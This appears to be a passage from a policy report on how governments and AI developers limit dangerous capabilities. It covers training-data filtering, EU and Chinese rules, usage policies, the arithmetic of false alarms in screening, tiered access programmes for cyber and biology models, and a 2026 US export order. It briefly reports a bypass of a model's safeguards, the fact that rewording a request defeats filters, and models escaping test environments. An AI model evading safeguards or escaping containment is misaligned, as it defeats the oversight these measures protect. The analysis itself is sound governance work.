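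For data that are already public, a government would have to put the duty on developers. It could require them to screen for listed subjects, keep records of what they removed, and test the finished model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for work on shared filters that keep weapons-relevant content out of training data. A shared filter would spare small developers the cost of building their own and give every developer the same definition of the hazard. The government could not publish all of the filter's details, because an exact list of dangerous documents would also help an attacker. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed.

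China already regulates training data, but with a different aim. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, told providers of generative AI to sample each source before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5 percent of its content was illegal or harmful. Providers also had to filter what they collected. A national standard building on these requirements took effect in November 2025. The committee's list of risks mainly covered political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights. A percentage limit makes some sense for offensive text, but it suits weapons knowledge poorly. A source with 10 billion tokens could pass with 500 million tokens of banned content, more than O'Brien and colleagues used to fine-tune their models.

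Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template covers the main datasets, the websites that supplied the most material, and the measures taken to remove illegal content. The summary is meant largely to help copyright holders. It might show that a developer collected data from a large scientific website, but not whether the developer then removed the virology papers.

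US nuclear law is much stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of atomic weapons or the production of nuclear material is "Restricted Data" from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has removed it from that category. No official has to classify it first, and the government applies the rule to private researchers too. A similar law for biology could cover a dangerous result before the scientist who produced it published it.

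The government has had trouble using even this law to control information that people could piece together from public sources. In 1979 it won a court order to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Secrecy would also do more harm in biology, because virologists work in universities, hospitals and companies around the world and need each other's data to follow outbreaks, while most nuclear weapons research took place in a few government laboratories. The levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose borrow the idea of controlling information from the moment it is created, but they would give legitimate researchers access.

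### Why cybersecurity is harder

Controls on data work best when the data are rare and expensive to replace. For example, measuring what a mutation does to a virus takes a laboratory, specialists and money. Few institutions hold the results, and a model cannot easily deduce them from a textbook.

Knowledge about cyberattacks is spread across the internet, and defenders need it. Companies publish descriptions of software flaws so that customers can repair them, and programmers study insecure code to learn how to write secure code. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) use coding skill as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness. Even if a developer removed every text on hacking from the training data, a model very good at reading and testing software could probably still find flaws.

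Anthropic's GRAM experiments are some evidence to the contrary. Cybersecurity was one of the four subjects, and deleting its module reduced the model's ability in cybersecurity without harming its general performance. But the tests measured only how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

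### Filter errors, synthetic data and inspection

Every filter depends on the program that labels the data. A classifier that works well in English may miss the same material in another language, and whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, a model was trained only on images that a labelling program had marked as safe, yet 16.6 percent of its outputs were unsafe. Fine-tuning it on safe images alone raised the figure to 25.3 percent. These results may not apply to scientific knowledge, but a law that demanded zero hazardous documents would raise the same problem of deciding what counts as hazardous.

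Synthetic data, which a model has generated, can also introduce hazardous knowledge. If a model trained on unfiltered data writes training text for a new one, the text may include facts that the developer removed from the original documents, in words that a blocklist does not contain. Developers would have to screen this text too, or generate it only with models trained on filtered data. Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate this problem in biology by including protein structures predicted by a model, as well as those measured in a laboratory, in their first level.

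An inspector would also need to check what data a developer used, and the model's weights contain no readable list of it. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of every file before training, so that swapping a file later would change its fingerprint. But checking files at random would not be enough. If one document in 100,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 will contain none about nine times in ten. The inspector would have to run a classifier over the whole dataset, which the developer may not want to hand over.

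A dishonest developer could also leave a dataset off the list. Compute records would not reveal the omission, because 300 million extra tokens would add less than one part in 60,000 to a 20-trillion-token training run. The inspector could test the finished model on the hazardous subject matter. A high score would justify an investigation but would not prove that the developer had broken the rule, since the model might have inferred the answers from permitted data. Inspection is easier when the hazardous data stay on a secured computer, where the data holder's records show who trained on them.

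## How could a law forbid particular uses?

A law can forbid a use of AI in several ways. It can ban anyone from selling or running a system for that purpose, punish the user, or require the developer to prevent the use. It can also leave the matter to contract, with the developer writing rules that customers must accept to get access. All four approaches work only if someone can tell the forbidden use from a permitted one.

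### Bans on a practice

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists practices that no company may carry out, whatever precautions it takes. Eight bans have applied since February 2025:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly
- predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime
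- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- identifying people in public by live biometric scanning for the police, with some exceptions

Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The bans differ in what a regulator has to prove. For face scraping, the regulator only has to prove that the scraping took place. For manipulation, the regulator must show that the technique impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and that significant harm resulted or was likely. The ban on inferring emotions depends on the place, so the same software can be lawful in a shop and unlawful in an office. An inspector can check where a system is used much more easily than how someone intended to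 use its answers.

Nothing on the list concerns weapons, hacking or dangerous biology, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The EU added two more bans after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. On January 2, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had created sexualised images of children, apparently in breach of xAI's acceptable use policy. Two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) described xAI's new technical blocks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's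 *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

The bans came eleven months after the scandal, which is quick for European law, because legislators added them to a bill that was already under way. The original proposal of November 2025 contained neither ban, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had rushed the bans and bypassed the Act's own procedure for reviewing the list. It also complained that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home.

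### Duties on the developer

The new bans also make developers responsible for some misuse they did not intend. A developer breaks the law by selling a system meant for making the forbidden images. It also breaks the law if its system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making forbidden material, so accidental outputs and lawful work on a badly protected system are not violations.

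The example safeguards in the regulation's preamble include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the misuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. Developers must expect users to try to get around the safeguards and correct reported failures. But the duty covers only misuse that needs no "significant technical modification" of the system. It is unclear whether cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals would count as significant, which matters a great deal for open-weight models.

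China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI impose a broader duty. Providers must warn users who engage in illegal activities, limit the functions they can use, or suspend or end their service (Klyman, 2024, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*). The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies, but not to enforce them.

A legislature could adopt a safeguard duty like the EU's for weapons or cyberattacks, but the outputs would be harder to judge than sexual images. A reviewer can usually see that an image is sexual, though not whether the person in it consented. A program that tests a server for flaws can be used to defend the server or to attack it, so the code alone would not show a violation.

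### Penalties for the user

Computer-crime law avoids this difficulty by judging the person. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorisation, or to damage one deliberately by sending it malicious code. Such a law places no new duties on developers or honest users.

Some criminal laws also cover people who supply tools. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. A prosecutor would struggle to apply that to the developer of a general-purpose model, since nearly all of the developer's customers use the model for something else.

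A single act, such as making child sexual abuse material with AI, may violate both the AI Act and national criminal law. The 2026 regulation allows prosecution under either, but EU countries must respect the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same conduct.

### What developers' contracts said in 2024

Until recently, most limits on the use of general-purpose models came from developers' acceptable use policies. Klyman, a Stanford researcher, collected the April 2024 policies of 30 developers, 12 of which had released the weights of their main model. Klyman recorded every distinct use the policies prohibited and found 127 categories. Anthropic's policy named 69 of them, the most of any developer, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six.

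Of the 30 policies, 26 explicitly banned misinformation and 26 explicitly banned harassment, but only 21 explicitly banned harm to children and only seven explicitly banned weapons. The figure for weapons is low partly because Klyman counted a ban only if the policy used nearly the same words as the category, and all 30 policies had a general ban on illegal content. Still, Klyman suggested, based on this pattern, that some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to an assessment of harm.

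Outsiders knew little about how developers enforced their policies. In a blog post of the same title, Klyman cited an earlier Stanford review of ten leading developers. Only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they took enforcement action. Cloud companies that offered several developers' models would have had to enforce several different policies, and Klyman found little evidence that they had built the tools to do so. Developers of open-weight models could rarely see how people used them.

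### What the contracts say now

The main developers' current policies differ widely in detail. The latest revision of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and shorter. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to an open-weight model.

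| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattack | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No designing, making or testing weapons, writing targeting software or arming drones | No finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's authorisation; no malware | No biological weapons; no making agents deadlier, more transmissible or harder to treat |
| OpenAI | No developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones | No breaching or destroying other people's systems | Bans biological weapons along with other weapons |
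| Google | Does not name weapons, but bans inciting violence and illegal activity | No malware, phishing or disruption of infrastructure | Does not name biology, but bans instructions for making illegal substances |
| Meta | No military uses or illegal weapons | No malicious code | No activities subject to the US biological weapons statute |

Meta's reference to the biological weapons statute is fairly new. The equivalent clause for the earlier Llama 3 did not include it. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which now covers Grok, bans developing biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction in a single line.

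A short policy may be as strict as a detailed one, because a ban on illegal activity already covers most work on biological weapons. But a scientist can see more clearly from a detailed policy which work is prohibited. For example, Anthropic's ban on making a pathogen more transmissible applies whether or not the user wants a weapon.

Companies can also change contracts much faster than legislatures can change laws. Anthropic (2025) added a section on computer attacks because its models had become better at acting on their own. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 revisions since February 2021. In November 2022, the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications and switched to monitoring for violations.

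An AI company's published usage policy may not contain all the terms that apply to a customer. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, and Google can grant them where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions for government customers, and this practice is central to its dispute with the Pentagon. Klyman warned in 2024 that such private contracts can mislead regulators and the public, who see only the published terms.

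A contract term also does nothing by itself to stop a model from producing forbidden material, as the Grok scandal showed.

### How a provider enforces a ban

Enforcement usually begins with the provider's screening program, which can block a response immediately or flag it for later review. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* support page. Google notifies users when it confirms a violation, can restrict their accounts for repeated violations, and allows appeals. Anthropic's penalties range from a warning to the loss of access.

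Reviewers need records of an account's past activity to investigate it, but many business customers want the provider to promise to delete their data at once. Anthropic's service terms now override such promises for certain models. A law that required providers to investigate misuse would probably have to specify how long they keep these records and who may read them.

Providers can also report users to the authorities. OpenAI and SpaceXSI report child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. US law requires online services to report such material when they learn of it, but not to search for it. OpenAI's policy contains no similar commitment to report attempts to make a weapon or attack a network. A legislature could require such reports, but it would have to decide how sure a provider must be before reporting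 someone.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate screening program mostly flags innocent requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of them malicious, and its screening program detects 99 percent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of innocent ones. Each day it would flag about 10 malicious requests and about 5,000 innocent ones.

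Malicious requests flagged = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

Innocent requests flagged = 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Share of flags that are real = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.2 percent, or about 1 in 500

Detecting every malicious request would barely change this result, because correct flags would rise only from 9.9 to 10 a day. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05 percent would help much more. The program would then flag about 500 innocent requests a day, and about 1 flag in 50 would be correct.

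If the service blocks every flagged request, it turns away one innocent request in 200. These errors will fall unevenly, because a program that looks for dangerous biology will often flag virologists but rarely people asking for recipes. If virologists and security researchers sent 20,000 requests a day and received all 5,000 false alarms, the service would block a quarter of their requests. Anthropic accordingly tells users in its policy that a block does not in itself mean they have broken the rules.

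Human reviewers can correct these mistakes, but at five minutes each, 5,010 flags a day would take about 418 hours, the work of 52 people on eight-hour shifts. A service with a thousand times as many requests would need about 52,000 reviewers. A provider could first run a slower, more accurate program on the flagged requests. If that program caught 95 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the innocent ones, reviewers would have about 109 cases a day, of which about nine would be real. This assumes that the two programs make different mistakes, but the second may well misclassify the same virology questions as the first.

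Review also reduces innocent users' privacy. If people read every flagged conversation, they would read about 1.8 million innocent ones a year, some of them about illnesses, legal trouble or a company's secrets. Requiring the provider to report every flag to the police would be worse, since about 499 reports in 500 would concern someone who had done nothing wrong. It makes more sense to require a report after a person has reviewed the case.

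Strict enforcement can even hinder safety research. In 2024, according to Klyman, none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers who test models for weaknesses. OpenAI's current policy bans "unsolicited safety testing". The EU's new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material allows legitimate testing of whether a system complies.

### When every request looks harmless

Better screening cannot solve every case, because a forbidden purpose may not be visible in any single request. Someone planning to break into a company might ask for a summary of its public staff list, a polite email, and help with a program that checks which servers are online. An office manager, a salesperson and a network engineer might ask for the same things for legitimate work. Anthropic's rule on finding software flaws depends on whether the system's owner has agreed, and the user can lie about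 that.

A criminal court can take months to infer intent from messages, payments and what the defendant did afterwards, while a screening program has only the text of a request and perhaps a second to decide. No provider can therefore comply with a rule that requires it to block every request with a bad purpose.

One reply is that rules can apply to patterns of use. The screening program in the example misses 1 percent of malicious requests, so a person who rewords a request 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past it, if the attempts are independent. But the other attempts would produce dozens of flags on one account. An ordinary user who sends 100 requests has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of setting off five or more false alarms. A law could require providers to investigate accounts with many flags, without expecting them to judge each request correctly.

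Looking for patterns of flagged requests can also fail. A virologist may set off as many flags as an attacker, because the program repeatedly flags the same kind of legitimate work by mistake. An attacker can also divide a task among several accounts. Anthropic forbids this, but can enforce the rule only if it discovers that the accounts are connected. If the attacker uses several companies' models, no company sees the whole task unless the companies share records about their customers.

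Rules can also depend on who the user is. OpenAI forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses unless it has reviewed and approved them, and any exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic lets security and life-science professionals apply for adjusted safeguards. A law could similarly forbid a sensitive use except by approved users who state their purpose in advance. An investigator could then check whether a user's work matched the stated purpose, even if every request had looked harmless.

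## How could access be limited to approved customers?

A provider that serves only approved customers has to find out who they are, decide what each may do with the model, and keep checking afterwards. Banks already run similar checks on account holders, as does the US government on laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. Anthropic and OpenAI set up such programmes for their most capable models in 2026, and both now accept far more customers than they did at first.

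### The steps of a check

| Step | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | That a real person or registered company is applying | Whether the applicant is acting for someone else |
| Check ownership and sanctions lists | Whether a known owner is barred | Who the owner is, if the named one is a front |
| Establish the purpose | What work the applicant has done before | What it will do next |
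| Grant a tier | The most the account can obtain from the model | Whether the customer will keep to its stated purpose |
| Log use | What the customer asked and received | What the customer did with the answers |
| Review | Whether requests fit the stated purpose | Whether the customer does other work through another provider |
| Revoke | That the account gets no further answers | That nobody still uses the earlier ones |

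Checking identity is the easiest step to automate. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show an original government photo ID, and sometimes to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Comparing a name with a sanctions list takes seconds, but checking ownership takes longer. The US Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned people or companies together own 50 percent or more of it, so a provider has to find out who the shareholders are and who owns any that are companies.

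Checking a customer's purpose requires the most judgement. A firm that tests other companies' defences can show Anthropic a professional accreditation, or public credit for recently discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry, to a screenshot. These documents are better evidence of skill than of intent, since a criminal can hold the same certificate as an honest tester.

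### Anthropic's programmes

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave organisations it had chosen a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

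A week later Anthropic began offering the model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to approved organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explained that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model. The company therefore has to train only one model, and a customer's approval determines which safeguards apply.

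Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time because of US export controls, then restored it to a set of US organisations. Since October it has let security professionals apply for Mythos models through three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
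| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can apply to use a successor to the model that about 50 organisations had access to in April. But the lowest tier covers only defensive work, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. The tiers do not change the biology safeguards, because life scientists apply through a separate programme.

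By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their Mythos requests and answers for 30 days. Some organisations are exempt and can use the programme with no data retained. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so for now Anthropic admits only exempt organisations there.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI opened its programme to individuals much earlier. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued for objective criteria such as identity verification, because the company did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*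 (2026) described the approach as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

In August OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often models complied with requests for advanced attack techniques, which testers use with the system owner's permission. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent of these requests under normal safeguards and 2.0 percent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, complied with 95.0 percent. For requests of this kind, wrongly approving a customer for Red is therefore far more serious than wrongly approving one for Blue.

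OpenAI has since tightened the conditions. In August it said both tiers were available to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. Blue does not reduce refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber, launched in November, requires a separate approval on top of Red. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, connects the model's greater caution about users' intent with a summer of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which is much less objective than checking a passport.

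Most organisations will use these models only through a supplier. OpenAI's Daybreak partners, including Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, can use the models in their own products and services. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the partner keeps control of the model and does not pass access on to its customers. Governments get access by a separate route. OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine in September to defend civilian infrastructure, and *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* (OpenAI) reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

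For biology, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research. At the launch in April 2026, OpenAI accepted only business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) set three conditions: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper safety oversight, and secure systems that only approved staff can use. Since September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply.

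OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. The Research tier offers the newest model for frontier work and requires a further review. Approval of a university does not extend to all its laboratories, and a separate plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities.

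### Bans by country and owner

Developers also turn customers away because of where they are or who owns them. OpenAI serves only customers in supported countries, and in July 2024 it began to block API traffic from elsewhere, including mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based in unsupported countries such as China. Until then, a Chinese company could get access through a subsidiary registered in another country.

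A fixed ownership percentage is easy to state but crude. A company with a 49 percent Chinese shareholder passes even if that shareholder effectively runs it, while a company with a passive 51 percent Chinese shareholder fails. Anthropic therefore also uses judgement in its cyber programme. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risks that someone will divert the model's capabilities and that a government will compel access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These considerations catch cases that a percentage misses, but applicants cannot easily predict or dispute the result.

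### Three applicants for one model

Suppose a hospital's security team, a small foreign university laboratory and a shell company all apply to a provider for access to a model with its cyber and biology safeguards removed.

The provider can identify the hospital from public records and confirm by telephone that the applicant works there. The team wants to investigate alerts and find out whether known flaws affect the hospital's equipment. For this defensive work it needs relaxed cyber safeguards, but no change to the biology safeguards. Anthropic would probably place it in the Defense tier, since running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the highest tier. If the hospital hires outside testers, the testing firm has to apply in its own name. The team's requests may contain patient information, which the hospital may not be allowed to leave with a provider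 for 30 days. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep such records in cloud storage they control.

The laboratory has five virologists at a university in Ghana and wants help analysing virus sequences. Its publications and the university's website show that it exists and what it studies. But the provider's reviewers may not know which Ghanaian body oversees biosafety, and the laboratory may have no security staff to meet the technical conditions. It could not use OpenAI's academic plan, so it would have to apply as an organisation and show the same oversight and security as a drug company. A reasonable provider would grant it something like the Discovery tier, without the relaxed cyber safeguards it doesn't need, and ask the university's biosafety committee to vouch for any riskier project.

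The shell company, which presents itself as a security consultancy, is 14 months old and has a website, one named director and two certified testers. These details come close to meeting Anthropic's conditions for a small testing firm, though Anthropic warns that meeting them does not guarantee approval. The provider should contact the client named in the reference, check the certificates with the body that issued them, and ask who owns and pays for the business. If the provider cannot establish who the owner is, it should refuse access. If everything is in order, the provider still cannot be certain that the company is genuine, so it could begin with the lowest tier of access and a few users before deciding whether to allow more.

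None of the applicants in this example should receive the model they asked for. The hospital and the laboratory each need only one set of safeguards partly relaxed. Separate access tiers for each subject therefore limit the harm from a wrong approval and make it easier to approve an applicant whose papers are incomplete.

### How well such checks work elsewhere

Banks must identify their customers, find out who owns the companies among them, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the identification step in *Global Shell Games* (2012). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up an anonymous company and emailed more than 3,700 firms that create companies for clients, in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Firms in rich countries complied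 less often than firms in tax havens. An AI provider that accepts a company registration as proof of identity is relying on the identity checks of firms like these.

Monitoring has a mixed record too. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That figure does not count the crimes that checks deter, which nobody can measure directly. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. Penalties that large encourage banks to check customers, but also to drop those who bring in little money. Many banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer businesses that work in poor countries. An AI provider facing similar penalties might well refuse the laboratory in Ghana.

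US rules for dangerous pathogens are much stricter and cover far fewer people. A laboratory must register before holding any pathogen on a government list, the FBI checks everyone who will have access, and officials inspect the site and approve each transfer. Somewhat more than 200 laboratories are registered. Inspectors can get to know that many laboratories well, which would be impossible with thousands of individual security researchers.

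Even so, registration has not prevented serious failures. A US Army facility in Utah shipped live anthrax to dozens of laboratories over about a decade, believing that it had killed the bacteria. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at another Army laboratory whose job included working with anthrax. He died before any trial. The FBI began checking individuals later, but a check of identity and criminal record would probably not have stopped a trusted employee.

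Strict registration also makes research more expensive. Dias and colleagues (2010) studied American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules of 2001 and 2002. The number of papers published per million dollars of funding fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level, though they did not find that scientists had abandoned the field. A similar drop in output may be acceptable when registration limits access to a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for a model that mainly finds flaws in office software.

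### Making the checks a legal duty

American proposals began with cloud companies. An executive order of January 2021 required the Department of Commerce to write rules for identifying their foreign customers, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers. In January 2024 the department proposed that cloud companies collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, identify the real owners of corporate customers, and report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had suggested a narrower scheme in 2023, covering only customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, so nearly all cloud customers would face no new checks.

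These rules are aimed at people who want to build a model. Someone who uses a finished model doesn't rent anything from a cloud company, so a rule for such users has to apply to the developer or whoever sells access. NTI's framework for biological AI tools takes this approach.

A law could improve on the voluntary programmes by setting the same minimum checks for every developer, so that an applicant rejected by one company cannot simply go to a less careful competitor. It could also give companies a clear legal basis for sharing the names of customers they have removed, and give refused applicants a right to written reasons and an independent appeal. At present Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days, but may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Legislators would have to set the penalties carefully, because a provider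 that is penalised for every wrong approval but never for a wrong refusal will refuse too many people.

### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

To run these checks, a provider collects passports, details of a customer's staff and records of its work. Security teams' records may describe unrepaired flaws, so anyone who stole them from the provider would learn how to break into many organisations. Letting customers keep their own records reduces this danger, but an investigator then needs the customer's cooperation to see them.

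Small users find it harder to apply than large companies, which already have accreditations, managed devices and staff to fill in applications. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) offers $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. This funding helps a hospital that cannot afford the model, but not a laboratory that cannot prove it is eligible. A simpler application or a trusted local body to vouch for the laboratory would help it more.

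Axios calls the developers kingmakers because security companies now compete partly on which models they can use. The developers also sell security products themselves. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its own scanning product in August, while it was still working with partners to build the model into theirs. In October, it was not yet reviewing applications from approved customers who wanted to build such products. Anthropic had a safety reason for moving slowly, since each new product gives people another way to reach the model. But an outside body that decided on access would have no product of its own to favour.

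Checks on customers also fail if an approved customer passes the model on. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access or build it into products for others, and Anthropic requires separate approval for any work done for clients. Ordinary accounts can be misused on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest user could easily reach. A passport check on every account would make such an operation much more expensive, but it would also burden millions of ordinary users.

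Account theft is harder to prevent because the real customer has already passed every check. If a provider approves 2,000 organisations with 50 users each, and attackers take over one account in 10,000 each year, they will gain ten accounts with relaxed safeguards annually. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore tightened their login rules. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys in its lowest tier on December 15.

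A provider can also give customers the model's results without letting them direct the model. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can direct it, and that someone who receives only a patch or a security alert can do much less harm. Its scanning product works this way. It checks code the customer owns and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Someone who stole such an account could still read about the customer's unrepaired flaws, but could not tell the model to attack anyone else.

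## What happened when the United States restricted access to named models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identified the order as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. The department never published its reasons, and no court decided whether the order was lawful.

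### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary review of the most capable models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

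The agencies also had to design a framework that would let a developer:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so if partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would wait about six weeks after the government first received it. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

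The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

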